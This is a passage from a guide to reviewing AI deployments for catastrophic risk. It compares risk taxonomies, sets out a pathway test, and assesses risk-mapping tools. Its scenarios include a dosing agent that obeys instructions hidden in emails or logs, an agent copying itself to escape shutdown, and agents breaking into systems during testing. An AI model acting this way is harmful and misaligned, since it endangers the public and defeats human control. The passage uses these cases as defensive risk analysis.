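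Of the entries that could be classified, 62% concerned risks after deployment and 13% concerned risks before it. These percentages describe what the lists contain, so they don't show where accidents happen. They do suggest that a borrowed list may neglect risks during testing and development. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation.

### Sorting by harm

Appendix 1 of the EU Code, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, names four "specified systemic risks":

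- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, when humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- cyber offence, meaning large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure;
- harmful manipulation, which distorts the beliefs or behavior of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

Providers must always assess these four risks and look for others, as CSET (2025), a Georgetown University research center, explains. The AI Act itself describes systemic risk more broadly. Its Recital 110 includes major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, and harm to democratic processes or economic security.

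Appendix 1 also lists sources of risk, which are often more useful for reviewing a deployment than the four headings. It lists 14 capabilities (what a model can do), 10 propensities (what it tends to do), and 13 affordances and other factors in its surroundings. At the water utility, the agent's ability to use tools is a capability, its occasional unreliability is a propensity, and its write access to the dosing controller is an affordance. Each may be harmless alone, but together they form most of a pathway to a dangerous overdose. The Code uses "affordances" more loosely than the review does, and its list also includes factors such as the number of users and how easily someone could steal the model.

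The Code counts a risk as systemic only if it is specific to capabilities at or beyond the level of the most advanced models. This condition doesn't suit a deployment review. A utility that gave an older, weaker model control of its chlorine could injure hundreds of people, and the risk still wouldn't count as systemic. The reviewer can use the Code's four headings without this condition.

The MIT taxonomy is much wider. Slattery and colleagues divide its 24 subdomains among seven domains:

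- discrimination and toxicity;
- privacy and security;
- misinformation;
- malicious actors and misuse;
- human-computer interaction;
- socioeconomic and environmental harm;
- AI system safety, failures and limitations.

The paper suggests using the taxonomy's subdomains as a checklist in design reviews. Their breadth helps a reviewer notice risks that a shorter list leaves out, such as operators who trust a system too much or agents that interfere with one another. But the taxonomy doesn't record how likely or severe each risk is, so it puts toxic content on the same level as weapons of mass destruction. A reviewer who gave every subdomain equal time would spend most of the review on harms that could never reach societal scale.

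Both lists mix harms with the ways they come about. The Code includes "loss of control", which is a way for things to go wrong and could lead to almost any harm. The MIT taxonomy puts competition between developers, a cause, in the same domain as concentration of power, a result.

*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026), written at a firm that audits AI systems, treats this mixing as a serious flaw. It argues that an auditor needs to separate a risk from the mechanisms by which it surfaces and from its underlying causes. The distinction is useful in a review because the reviewer estimates the size of the harm, tests the mechanism and recommends changes to the cause.

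### One case under four lists

The table below matches the lists to eight imagined events. The matches are approximate, and two careful readers could disagree about several of them.

| Event | Four-source scheme | EU Code | MIT taxonomy | Accountability tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A terrorist uses a public chatbot to help make a pathogen. | Malicious use | CBRN | Weapons and cyberattacks; dangerous capabilities | Worse than expected, or willful indifference |
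| A state builds an AI system to attack another country's power grid. | AI race; malicious use | Cyber offence | Weapons and cyberattacks | State weaponization |
| A political group uses a commercial model to deceive millions of voters. | Malicious use | Harmful manipulation | Disinformation and influence at scale | Worse than expected, or willful indifference |
| An agent copies itself to avoid being shut down. | Rogue AIs | Loss of control | AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities | Worse than expected, or willful indifference |
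| Rival developers skip safety tests to launch first. | AI race | None of the four | Competitive dynamics | Willful indifference |
| Staff give an agent the wrong permissions, and it releases toxic gas. | Organizational risks | CBRN, on a broad reading | Lack of robustness, loosely | Bigger or worse than expected |
| Trading agents from many firms crash a market. | AI race, loosely | None of the four | Multi-agent risks | Diffusion of responsibility |
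| A few companies gain control of most of an economy. | Malicious use, if deliberate | None of the four | Power centralization | Depends on who acted and why |

A case from the water utility shows how much the answers can differ. An intruder hides an instruction in a supplier's email. The dosing agent follows it at night and orders ten times the normal dose of chlorine. Nothing at the plant stops the command, and the overdose seriously injures 200 residents, four times the statutory threshold.

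Under the four-source scheme, this is malicious use because an intruder started it. It is also an organizational risk because the utility had no dose cap and nobody on site had the authority to stop the agent. It isn't a case of rogue AI, since the agent followed an instruction and had no goal of its own.

A strict reader of the Code might find that none of its four risks applies, because the attack was simple and the intruder didn't use the model's hacking skills. A more generous reader could choose cyber offence, because the target was critical infrastructure, or CBRN, because that heading includes chemical accidents. In the MIT taxonomy, the case fits at least three subdomains: security vulnerabilities, weapons and mass harm, and lack of robustness.

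If the reviewer treats the utility as the creator of the deployment, the case's place in the accountability tree depends on what the utility's files show about its managers. If they saw the agent only as a way to save on chemicals, the case would fall under "bigger than expected". If an engineer had warned them in writing that the controller accepted any dose, and they went ahead anyway, it would be "willful indifference".

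In a second version of the case, there is no intruder. A chlorine sensor sticks at a low reading, the agent raises the dose tenfold to compensate, and the same 200 people are hurt. Malicious use and the security subdomain no longer apply. This difference matters for mitigation because screening suppliers' emails would have prevented only the first version, whereas a dose cap in the controller would have prevented both. Both versions still need the same emergency plan, which a reviewer could miss with a list sorted only by cause. A list sorted only by harm could hide the difference in causes.

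Because the categories overlap, the number of categories a deployment falls under is a poor measure of its risk. The intruder's email falls under three MIT subdomains but is a single pathway. The reviewer should use the categories to find pathways, then count and assess the pathways.

### Organizational risk as a condition

Hendrycks and colleagues have good reason to make organizational risk its own category. They classify catastrophes by their source, and some start inside an institution without any attacker or much competition. In 1979, for example, a Soviet military research facility in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax spores after a procedural failure and poor maintenance, killing at least 66 people.

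Weak institutions make the other risks worse, so a separate row for organizational risk can mislead in a review of one deployment. The reviewer might mark the institution as weak in that row and then assess every other row as if it were sound. In an example from Hendrycks and colleagues that spans three of their four categories, competition leads a company to spend less on information security, someone leaks its model as a result, and a malicious group gets hold of it.

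If operators at the utility catch nine out of ten dangerous commands, one in ten gets through. If they mute the alarms and catch only five out of ten, five times as many get through, whether the commands come from an intruder, a faulty sensor or the agent itself. This single organizational fault therefore raises the risk on every pathway that relies on operators to notice dangerous commands.

The review therefore treats organizational exposure as a condition that affects all categories, and gives it a separate finding. Accidents still need their own row to describe the events themselves, because removing "organizational risks" from the list would otherwise also remove accidents like the stuck sensor. The separate finding covers how likely the institution's staff are to cause, miss or mishandle such events.

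An AI race can usually be treated in the same way. The water utility's vendor may be in a race even though the utility isn't, so the reviewer can ask whether commercial pressure led the vendor to shorten its tests. A race belongs on the list as a separate risk only when the deployment could intensify it, as an AI company's internal research agent might.

### How long the list should be

People who study these lists disagree about whether short ones leave out too much or long ones achieve too little.

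Maynard argues against short lists in *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* (Future of Being Human). He compared safety and compliance documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026. In his account, risks tend to stay in a company's own framework if they are measurable, severe, easy to audit and cheap to address without losing ground to competitors. He uses the term "orphan risks" for those that don't meet these criteria and end up with no one responsible for them.

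His main example is persuasion. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, tracked it as one of four risk categories, with its own scale from low to critical. The company removed it in April 2025. By then the framework was limited to severe harms, which OpenAI defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its usage policies and its investigations of misuse. In May 2026, OpenAI included a similar risk, "harmful manipulation", in a document it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the EU.

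Maynard sees little evidence that the risk suddenly grew that year, and he thinks the category returned because of the law. The timing supports him, though this is one category at one company. OpenAI's decision also had a reasonable argument behind it, since a framework for preventing mass death loses focus if it covers every social harm. But the usage policies that replaced the category gave outsiders no published threshold for persuasion and no commitment about what OpenAI would do if a model crossed one. Maynard's paper is a preprint, and he developed it from an earlier version written with Fable 5, a model made by Anthropic, which is one of the four companies he compares.

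A survey of experts also suggests that short lists omit important risks. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate the 24 MIT subdomains in a Delphi study, in which participants rate anonymously, read each other's reasons and then rate again. The five risks with the highest expected severity over the next five years were dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralization and false information. Competitive dynamics tied for first, with a mean severity of 3.49 out of 5. The Code's four risks include neither competitive dynamics nor power centralization.

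The experts also gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by late 2030 if organizations and governments add no further mitigations. They gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance and competitive dynamics 16.6%. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it reached the higher research threshold for deaths or financial loss, or caused intangible harm on a similar scale.

The ranking is more useful than the percentages, which Saeri and colleagues describe as summaries of expert belief and not calibrated frequencies. Some experts may have had the financial threshold in mind and others the death toll. Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that the risks overlap. For example, an AI system that helped someone make a bioweapon would fit both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", so adding the percentages together would count some disasters twice.

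Galdon Clavell and colleagues make the opposite complaint. They argue that almost all the existing lists name risks without showing how to test for them, and that the MIT taxonomy is a map and not a working tool. Their alternative has 70 subcategories, each intended to be narrow enough for a single test procedure. They demonstrate the method on the leaking of personal data:

1. The tester places email addresses in a model's context and tries to make it reveal them.
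2. The tester records how often it does. An early version of GPT-4 revealed none when it had seen no examples of such leaks, 51% after one example and 84% after three.
3. Fixed bands convert each rate into a severity score, in this case 1, 4 and 5 out of 5.
4. The worst score sets the grade, which is E, the lowest.

This improves on a list of names, and using the worst score is sensible because an average would have hidden how quickly the model's refusals broke down. But the numbers come from a published benchmark, not an audit of a live system. Eticas has run the whole procedure only on examples from privacy and fairness, where a tester can repeat a small failure hundreds of times, whereas nobody can measure the rate at which a deployment causes pandemics. Eticas also keeps most of its mechanisms and severity bands private, so outsiders cannot check how it would grade other risks.

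Dropping every risk category that has no test would recreate Maynard's problem, since risks can become orphan risks because they are hard to measure. Galdon Clavell and colleagues partly avoid this by leaving a visible gap where a known mechanism has no test yet. A reviewer can do the same by keeping the category on the list with the note "no accepted test".

### A default list

Galdon Clavell and colleagues conclude that no single taxonomy suits every purpose, and that applies here too. For most deployments, a reasonable default is a short working list of six headings, followed by a quick check against the MIT subdomains:

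- CBRN weapons and accidents;
- cyber offence;
- harmful manipulation;
- loss of control;
- major accidents and disruption of critical services, whatever the cause;
- slow or collective harms, such as concentration of power and failures that spread among many systems.

The first four categories come from the Code, so a deployer can compare its findings with the vendor's safety documents, which may use the same headings. The fifth comes from Recital 110, and both versions of the chlorine case clearly fit under it. The sixth covers Critch and Russell's diffusion of responsibility and two MIT subdomains (power centralization and multi-agent risks). Nobody has tested this combination against the alternatives.

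For each pathway under these headings, the reviewer should also record who or what would start it, whether anyone would intend the harm, and who is responsible for preventing it. The first two details come from the MIT causal scheme and distinguish harm caused by an intruder from harm caused by a stuck sensor. Naming a responsible person makes it less likely that a risk will be neglected.

The reviewer checks the MIT subdomains last. For each one, the reviewer asks whether this deployment could plausibly push that risk past the statutory threshold or do lasting damage to an institution. At ten minutes each, the 24 subdomains take four hours. For a dosing agent, the answer to most will be a quick "no", but "overreliance and unsafe use" might prompt the reviewer to ask whether the operators still read the chlorine gauges themselves. If they don't, the reviewer includes that in a pathway under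 major accidents.

A large AI developer should add a seventh heading for competitive dynamics, because its release decisions affect how fast its rivals move. A small deployer can leave that heading out, but it shouldn't drop a heading just because the risk is hard to measure. A bank whose chatbot advises two million customers may have no good test for harmful manipulation. It should keep the heading, state that it has no good test, and name the person who will look for one before the next review.

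## Deciding which categories a deployment touches

To decide whether a category such as "cyber offence" applies to a deployment, the reviewer writes down a specific pathway by which the deployment could cause that kind of harm, then checks whether any step is missing. The category name helps the reviewer know where to look, but it is too broad to settle the question by itself.

### The pathway test

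Each pathway has five links:

- the trigger, which is the attack, fault or mistake that starts the chain;
- the capability, which is what the model must be able to do for the chain to continue;
- the affordance, such as a permission, that the chain depends on;
- the route to scale, which is how one act comes to harm many people or a whole institution;
- the harm, which the reviewer compares with the thresholds for deaths, injuries, money and institutional damage.

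The test has four steps:

1. Write the pathway in a sentence or two, from trigger to harm.
2. Mark each link present, absent or unknown, and note the evidence.
3. Keep the category if at least one pathway under it has no absent link.
4. Turn every unknown link into a question, with a named person to answer it and a date.

The table shows the test applied to the water utility's dosing agent, whose account can also start and stop the pumps. In this pathway, someone hides an instruction in a maintenance log, and the agent rapidly switches the pumps on and off. The pressure surges burst a main pipe, dirty groundwater gets in, and hundreds of residents fall seriously ill.

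| Link | Evidence | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger: an outsider writes in the log | The log's user list includes 14 accounts at outside contractors. | Present |
| Capability: the model obeys instructions hidden in data | The vendor tested for this, but on an earlier version. | Unknown |
| Affordance: the agent can switch the pumps | The live account list shows the permission. | Present |
| Route to scale: surges break a pipe that serves a large area | No engineer has modelled rapid switching. | Unknown |
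| Harm: more than 50 serious injuries | The main pipe serves 90,000 people and two hospitals. | Present |

No link is absent, so the heading "major accidents and disruption of critical services" applies. The reviewer now has one question for the vendor and another for a hydraulic engineer. If the utility removes the pump permission and the controller then rejects a pump command from the agent's account, the affordance link is absent and this pathway is broken.

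The reviewer should mark a link absent only on evidence like that refused command. If the only evidence is a manager's assurance, the reviewer should mark the link unknown. The standard has to be high because marking any one link absent dismisses the whole pathway. If a reviewer wrongly marks real links absent 5% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, they will dismiss about 23% of real five-link pathways.

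At this stage, a link counts as present even if a filter, prompt or approval rule is meant to block it. The agent's prompt could forbid it to touch the pumps, but the permission would still exist. If the reviewer dropped the pathway because of the prompt, nobody would check whether the prompt works.

Reviewers should take particular care over the route to scale, because it separates a societal-scale pathway from an ordinary fault. A bank's chatbot that misleads one customer causes a small loss. If it repeats a planted rumor about the bank's collapse to two million customers, a tenth of them might try to withdraw their savings on the same day. They would not lose their money, so the reviewer would have to argue that the harm is lasting damage to an institution.

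The reviewer keeps a category if any pathway is unbroken, and marks it "does not apply" only after breaking every pathway anyone has proposed. Even then, there may be others that nobody has written down. This rule will keep some categories that don't belong. To limit the wasted effort, the reviewer can start with whichever unknown link is quickest to check. For example, reading the log's user list takes ten minutes, while a hydraulic model may take weeks.

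The test is a synthesis that nobody has trialled in this form. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes one precedent, a method in which analysts start from a system's capabilities, domain knowledge and affordances and trace pathways to harm. It also finds that many AI companies' safety frameworks focus mainly on what models can do or tend to do, and cover affordances and the setting less systematically. The test has a separate affordance link to correct for that.

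### Finding pathways to test

Ziosi and colleagues review the main techniques safety engineers use to generate pathways. In a hazard and operability study, a team applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" to each part of a process. For the dosing agent, the team would ask what happens if it sends no command, too large a command or too small a one. A structured what-if session uses looser prompts about things like timing and amount. Both techniques work forward from a deviation to its effects.

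Fishbone analysis works backward from a harm, such as 200 residents with chlorine injuries. The team puts the harm at the fish's head and draws possible causes as bones leading to it. This is useful when nobody knows what might start the chain of events, but it is poorly suited to causes that feed back on one another, such as competition between companies. Reviewers should use at least one technique that works forward and one that works backward.

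Expert surveys can help a reviewer decide which risks to examine first. Saeri and colleagues asked experts to rate how vulnerable 14 industry sectors are to each MIT risk domain, and a reviewer could start with the domains that score highest for the deployer's sector. But a sector rating can't show whether a particular utility gave its agent control of its pumps.

The following screening questions are mainly meant to help the reviewer think of triggers, so they are grouped by four causes of catastrophe rather than by the six headings of the default list. For each "yes" or "don't know", the reviewer should write at least one pathway and file it under whichever heading fits the harm.

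For malicious use:

- Can anyone outside the deploying team put text, files or sensor data in front of the model?
- Could a user get help with a weapon, an attack or a mass deception that would be hard to get elsewhere?
- Do the system's credentials reach money, machinery or records that an attacker would want?
- Could one person use the system against thousands of targets at once?

For loss of control:

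- Can the system take a harmful action before a person sees it?
- Can it change its own instructions, permissions or monitoring, or start further copies of itself?
- Has this model worked around a restriction or hidden its actions in any test?
- Could it keep acting after the responsible person tries to stop it?

For competitive pressure:

- Did the developer or deployer shorten a test, or skip one, to meet a launch date?
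- Does either company's policy allow weaker safeguards if a rival has weaker ones?
- Would this launch push rivals to release something similar sooner?
- Would commercial losses make it hard to switch the system off?

For organizational accidents:

- Could one wrong setting, command or update cause serious harm before anyone notices?
- Does a test version have a route to live systems or the internet?
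- Is there any hour when nobody on site has the authority to stop the system?
- Do staff still know how to do the work without it?

At the utility, the answer to the first question about malicious use is yes, because the maintenance log has outside accounts. The unsupervised night shift is a problem under both loss of control and organizational accidents. A small deployer can usually skip the question about rivals' launches, but not the other questions about competitive pressure.

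Reviewers may find the answer to the question about rivals' safeguards in a vendor's published policy. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the research organization GovAI, examines how frontier model developers take competitors' models into account when assessing risk. Thirteen organizations had published safety frameworks by October 2025, and at least six (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk compared with competitors' models.

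### Marginal risk

The comparison with competitors is a disputed use of a sensible idea. *Marginal risk* is the risk a system adds to what would exist without it:

marginal risk = risk with the deployment − risk at the baseline

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) applies this formula to a system that helps officials evaluate bids for public contracts. Nobody has a list of the correct decisions, so the analysis compares an evaluation by one human and an AI system with an evaluation by two humans. The risk in the formula has several components, including safety, security, fairness, privacy and cost. A reviewer should assess these separately, because lower costs don't help someone the system injures.

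The answer depends heavily on the baseline. Williams and colleagues list four that AI developers could use: human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* makes a simpler distinction between a world without modern AI systems and one that already includes the most dangerous models available. It finds that developers don't consistently specify which they mean. A vendor's claim of "no significant marginal risk" is therefore hard to interpret unless the vendor names the baseline.

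In the pathway test, marginal risk matters most at the capability link. An operator at the utility could ask the dosing agent how to make a nerve agent. But if the vendor offers the public the same model with the same filters, the utility's deployment gives that operator almost nothing new. The reviewer can record the pathway, note that the deployment adds little risk, and move on. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies the same reasoning to models that anyone can download. Such a model adds minimal risk if it only reproduces what people can already get cheaply and easily. The paper also notes that most current evaluations don't systematically compare models with such baselines, so reviewers will often have to mark the comparison unknown.

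The comparison should cover each step where the system might help. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) divides cyberattacks into seven steps and assesses what AI adds at each. A single overall comparison could miss a system that adds little to most of an attack but removes its hardest step.

Affordances need a different baseline because, although many models can write a pump command, no public chatbot has an account on this utility's controller. The right comparison is the plant as it ran before the agent arrived, when operators set the dose by hand. Other utilities with worse controls are irrelevant, since their carelessness doesn't protect these residents. European transport regulation has a similar principle that a new system must be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art.

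The companies that compare themselves with competitors reasonably argue that if a rival has already released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, a determined attacker will use that model. Strict safeguards elsewhere may then be a heavy burden and protect nobody. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI said it would adjust its safeguards in response to a rival's release only if overall risk did not meaningfully rise. It also said it would publicly acknowledge any such adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

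Williams and colleagues doubt that a company can establish that last condition. The company would have to judge a rival's capabilities and safeguards from outside, when developers already have trouble assessing their own. Accidents also differ from attacks because a second unsafe product harms its own users even if other unsafe products already exist. An attacker might also combine two models with different strengths to do something neither could do alone.

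*marginal risk is bs*, a LessWrong post, also objects that there are only three to ten frontier developers, so on a naive calculation each one's share of the total risk is between a tenth and a third. If the total risk is unacceptable, even a tenth of it may be unacceptable.

Small increases in risk also accumulate. If each new version of a product is 5% riskier than the last, the risk more than doubles after 15 versions, even though each review found an increase of only 5%. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this a slippery slope. It rejects using every available model as a baseline for comparison, because some widely distributed models lack adequate safeguards and can already do significant harm.

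These objections are convincing against moving baselines, but a reviewer can still use marginal risk to decide which pathways to examine first, provided the record includes the baseline and its date and later reviews use the same baseline. The reviewer should still record a link as present when its marginal risk is low.

### Risks that build up across deployments

Even a fixed baseline won't help if the danger comes from many deployments together. Suppose that 200 utilities run the same vendor's dosing agent, and each serves 400,000 people. An update makes the agent add slightly too little chlorine when the water is warm. Over a hot summer, five in every million residents fall seriously ill. Each utility's service area has two cases, which local doctors may never connect with the water. Across all 80 million residents there are 400 cases, eight times the statutory threshold.

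The effects in this example simply add up. Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes a route that is harder to trace, in which smaller disruptions interact and amplify one another. It contrasts this "accumulative" route with a "decisive" one, in which a superintelligent system directly causes a catastrophe. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) summarizes the accumulative route as a series of shocks that weaken society's systems and their ability to respond, until cascading failures cause a collapse from which society does not recover.

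They also list a less obvious danger, in which every AI system does what its users intend. Competition and failures to coordinate lead people to rely on AI more and more, until institutions no longer respond to human feedback or control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) treats this kind of incremental development as an existential risk in its own right. Both hypotheses concern outcomes far beyond the statutory threshold, and the evidence for them is mostly argument. A smaller version of the second is easier to believe. For example, a utility saves money if it stops training operators to dose by hand, but if every utility in a region does this, none can send help to a neighbor.

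The objection to reviewing deployments one at a time is that each review can be accurate while the combined harm is still unacceptable. Applying the pathway test literally makes this problem worse. One utility cannot make 400 people ill through a small dosing error, so its reviewer would mark the route to scale as absent, and the reviewers at the other 199 utilities would do the same.

A better rule is to mark the route to scale by asking what would happen if every deployment of the same kind failed in the same way. This test alone would flag almost any popular product, so the reviewer also records contribution and concentration. *Contribution* is how much of the combined activity this deployment supplies. *Concentration* is how far all deployments of that kind depend on one model, supplier or source of data, and how quickly those deployments could manage without it.

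The utility's contribution is 400,000 of the 80 million residents, or 0.5%. Concentration is high because one vendor can update all 200 systems within a week. A utility of the same size that built its own dosing software would not depend on that vendor. The two deployments would look identical from the control room, but their concentration entries would differ.

This answers only part of the objection, since someone still has to add up the records. The vendor could do it because it knows its customers, and a regulator could do it if it collected the reviews. Ziosi and colleagues list as an open problem how to measure risk in a way that is comparable between systems and also captures what accumulates across all of them. The entries also wouldn't reveal an interaction that nobody had thought of. A favorable review of one deployment is weak evidence about slow or collective harms, and the reviewer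 should write that next to the heading.

### How well software maps risks

Mapping every heading takes time, and asking a language model which risks apply is an obvious shortcut. The most direct evidence on this approach comes from *LITMUS* (2026), by Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues at IBM Research. LITMUS combines a description of an AI system with one of the 24 MIT subdomains to form a claim that the risk applies to the system. It breaks the claim into smaller ones, searches the web for evidence on each, and estimates the probability that the evidence supports that smaller claim. It reports the risk as relevant if it finds support for more than half of them.

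Tirupathi and colleagues tested it on 320 pairs of a system and a risk. They took 200 from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and had a language model rewrite each incident as a plan for a system that had not yet failed. No database records which risks do *not* apply to a system, so they had ChatGPT write the other 120, five for each subdomain.

The evaluation compared LITMUS with GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI language model, which answered without retrieving evidence. Each method assessed every pair twice, once with a prompt claiming that the risk applied and once with a prompt denying it.

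| Prompt | Method | Real risks missed, of 200 | False alarms, of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risk applies | Plain model | 1 | 32 |
| The risk applies | LITMUS | 4 | 33 |
| The risk does not apply | Plain model | 0 | 55 |
| The risk does not apply | LITMUS | 23 | 11 |

When the prompt was worded to deny the risk, the plain model still flagged 46% of the no-risk pairs, against 9% for LITMUS. Tirupathi and colleagues conclude that the plain model is biased towards finding risks and that LITMUS is not sensitive to the wording. The results support the first conclusion better than the second. LITMUS made a similar number of errors under both prompts, 37 and 34, but its false alarms fell by two-thirds while its missed risks rose from 4 to 23.

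For a review of catastrophic risk, that change matters more than the total, because a false alarm takes some hours to check, while reviewers may never check a category they missed. Under the denying prompt, the plain model does better if one missed risk is worse than about two false alarms, and most reviewers would put the ratio far higher.

The plain model's caution is less useful than it seems, though, because a method that flagged everything would also miss nothing. Its explanations were also poor. Tirupathi and colleagues checked 75 of its citations, and only a third gave the exact title of a real publication. LITMUS links to pages that a reviewer can open, and it presents both sides when it finds evidence for each.

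A search for evidence can miss a real risk, as one of LITMUS's errors shows. The property company Zillow closed Zillow Offers, its business of buying and reselling homes, after inaccurate price predictions. The incident database lists the risk as a lack of capability or robustness. The anonymized description LITMUS received mentioned only a model that forecasts house prices to help users make decisions. LITMUS searched the literature, found studies of highly accurate price models, and treated them as evidence against the risk.

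Those studies may well have been right about price models in general. But Zillow was buying houses with its own money based on its forecasts, so it lost money when the forecasts were wrong. The description had left out the affordance and the route to scale, so LITMUS assessed little more than the capability. A reviewer using such a tool should give it the deployment record, because a short product summary risks the same mistake.

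The 120 synthetic pairs are the weakest part of the test. Many are too easy, such as an offline spell-checker with a fixed dictionary paired with environmental harm. Real reviews depend on less obvious cases, so the false-alarm rates could be higher in practice. Some labels are also doubtful. In one pair, unfair discrimination is labeled as no risk for a system that decides who gets credit using only cash-flow records. Income and spending can differ between social groups, so a method that flagged this risk might have been correct.

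LITMUS and the pathway test also treat missing evidence in opposite ways. If LITMUS's search is inconclusive, it reports the risk as unsupported, just as it does when it finds evidence against the risk. The pathway test marks the result "unknown" and keeps the category. Tirupathi and colleagues acknowledge that LITMUS's approach penalizes new hazards, and multi-agent risks did poorly for that reason. They recommend reading unsupported results of this kind as gaps in the evidence.

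Software is therefore useful for proposing pathways and finding documents, but it should not rule out a category. A reviewer can word each question two ways, one claiming the risk and one denying it, and investigate wherever the answers conflict. LITMUS needed two to three minutes for each assessment on a laptop, so running both versions for all 24 subdomains would take roughly two hours. A person should still open the sources and make every decision to mark a category "absent".

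### How far human reviewers agree

Human judgement is the usual check on such tools, but people disagree about these questions too. Three experts examined 50 of LITMUS's output records, and pairs of them gave the same answer 72% of the time on average. Agreement was 87% on whether a risk scenario fitted the system's purpose, but only 62% on whether LITMUS had correctly labelled the evidence as supporting or contradicting the risk. Because these figures concern the quality of the tool's records, they don't show how often experts would choose the same categories for a deployment from scratch, which a reviewer would most like to know.

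For *Atlas of AI Risks*, Bogucka, Šćepanović and Quercia (2024) used a language model to generate 138 uses of facial recognition, with lists of risks, benefits and mitigations for each. Three raters judged the lists for each use and overall accepted 93% of the risks as correct. But their agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation, was only 25% for risks and 23% for mitigations, compared with 47% for benefits. The intraclass correlation estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the items rather than from the raters.

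Raters can accept most of a list of risks and still have low agreement about which ones to reject. Suppose two raters each reject 7 risks out of 100, with no overlap. Each accepts 93%, and they give the same answer on 86 of the 100. Two people who each rejected 7% at random would agree about as often. These raters agree that the list is mostly right but not on which entries are wrong, and a reviewer needs that second kind of agreement to decide what to drop.

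The experts found too little information to give 14 of the uses a legal risk level, while the language model labelled all 14 low risk. Bogucka and colleagues count these as disagreements. In a safety review, the experts' answer is better, and an assistant that labels a use low risk when it lacks the information to judge could do real damage.

Experts may disagree most when the stakes are highest, as three experts did when rating the safety of AI responses in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (2026). Only about 27% of the variation in their scores reflected real differences between the responses. Much of the disagreement was systematic, because the experts held different views of what an AI system should do. Averaging their scores would have hidden those different views.

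More specific questions seem to help reviewers agree. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) had several language models score medical answers for risk, and measured their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement on severity was between 0.53 and 0.71 for categories with clear cues in the wording, such as a stated dose. It was lower for categories that require clinical judgement, at 0.31 for overconfident claims and 0.19 for high-alert medicines. The raters were models, so the comparison with human reviewers is loose, but the result is still a reason to ask about five concrete links before asking whether "loss of control" applies.

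Agreement among raters can also mislead. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), four raters sorted 87 requirements of the EU AI Act and agreed fairly well, at 0.69 on a similar scale. They shared a professional background, and the paper warns that agreement within such a group shows that the interpretation is consistent, not that it is valid. Agreement was lowest for the requirements about AI-specific sources of risk.

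For a deployment that could plausibly pass the statutory threshold, at least two and preferably three people should map the pathways separately from the same record. They should have different backgrounds; for example, one could be a plant operator, one a security specialist and one a researcher who studies AI models. If each missed a real pathway 20% of the time and their errors were independent, all three would miss it less than 1% of the time. Their errors won't be fully independent, but people with different backgrounds should be less likely to miss the same pathways.

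The group should keep every pathway that any member proposes until someone shows that one of its links is missing. A majority vote would be a mistake because one member may know something the others don't, such as a plant operator who knows that the night alarm is broken. Keeping every pathway lets in more false ones, but the group can remove those at the evidence stage. If members still disagree about a link, the group should record both sides' reasons and mark the link as unknown.

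### Learning from past incidents

Reports of earlier failures can suggest pathways that reviewers would not have thought of, but it is hard to decide which failures are relevant to a new system. Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *RiskLens*, built a tool for this from 2,034 recorded incidents and 10,443 AI products. It compares a product with past incidents on features such as technology, field of use and scale, then presents the closest matches with scenarios and suggested mitigations.

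Some of the most useful matches came from other industries. For a digital wallet, the tool retrieved an incident at the chatbot company Character AI in which users could see other people's private conversations and account details. The products have little in common, but both hold sensitive personal data. Tang and colleagues conclude that the lessons of an incident apply to a new system when the conditions that allowed the failure are also present there. A technically similar incident may be of little use if the new product already has a safeguard that would have stopped it.

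The 21 participants in a study of RiskLens were familiar with AI, but they were mostly graduate students and researchers rather than professional risk assessors. Each drew up a plan for assessing a product's risks, then revised it after using the tool. They rated their revised plans higher on all 11 qualities in the survey, including completeness and rigor. One participant said the first judgement had been "just like a gut feeling", and that the incident reports later gave reasons for it.

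This is encouraging but weak evidence that the tool improves risk assessment. Participants rated their own work, no independent reviewer scored the plans, and there was no comparison group. People who spent another hour on a plan without the tool might also rate their second draft higher. The automated tests are limited too, because GPT-4o judged the results and had also supplied the relevance scores used to train RiskLens. It chose RiskLens's matches over those of a simple text search in 86% of comparisons. The researchers checked 50 of its choices and agreed with 86% of them.

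The participants' comments may be the more lasting result. They led Tang and colleagues to add 13 features for comparing incidents, including how the failure happened, which vulnerable groups it affected, what safeguards existed and how fast the harm spread. A reviewer can use these without the software. At the utility, a reviewer would learn more by searching for incidents in which a system acted on hidden instructions or a faulty reading than by searching for "water".

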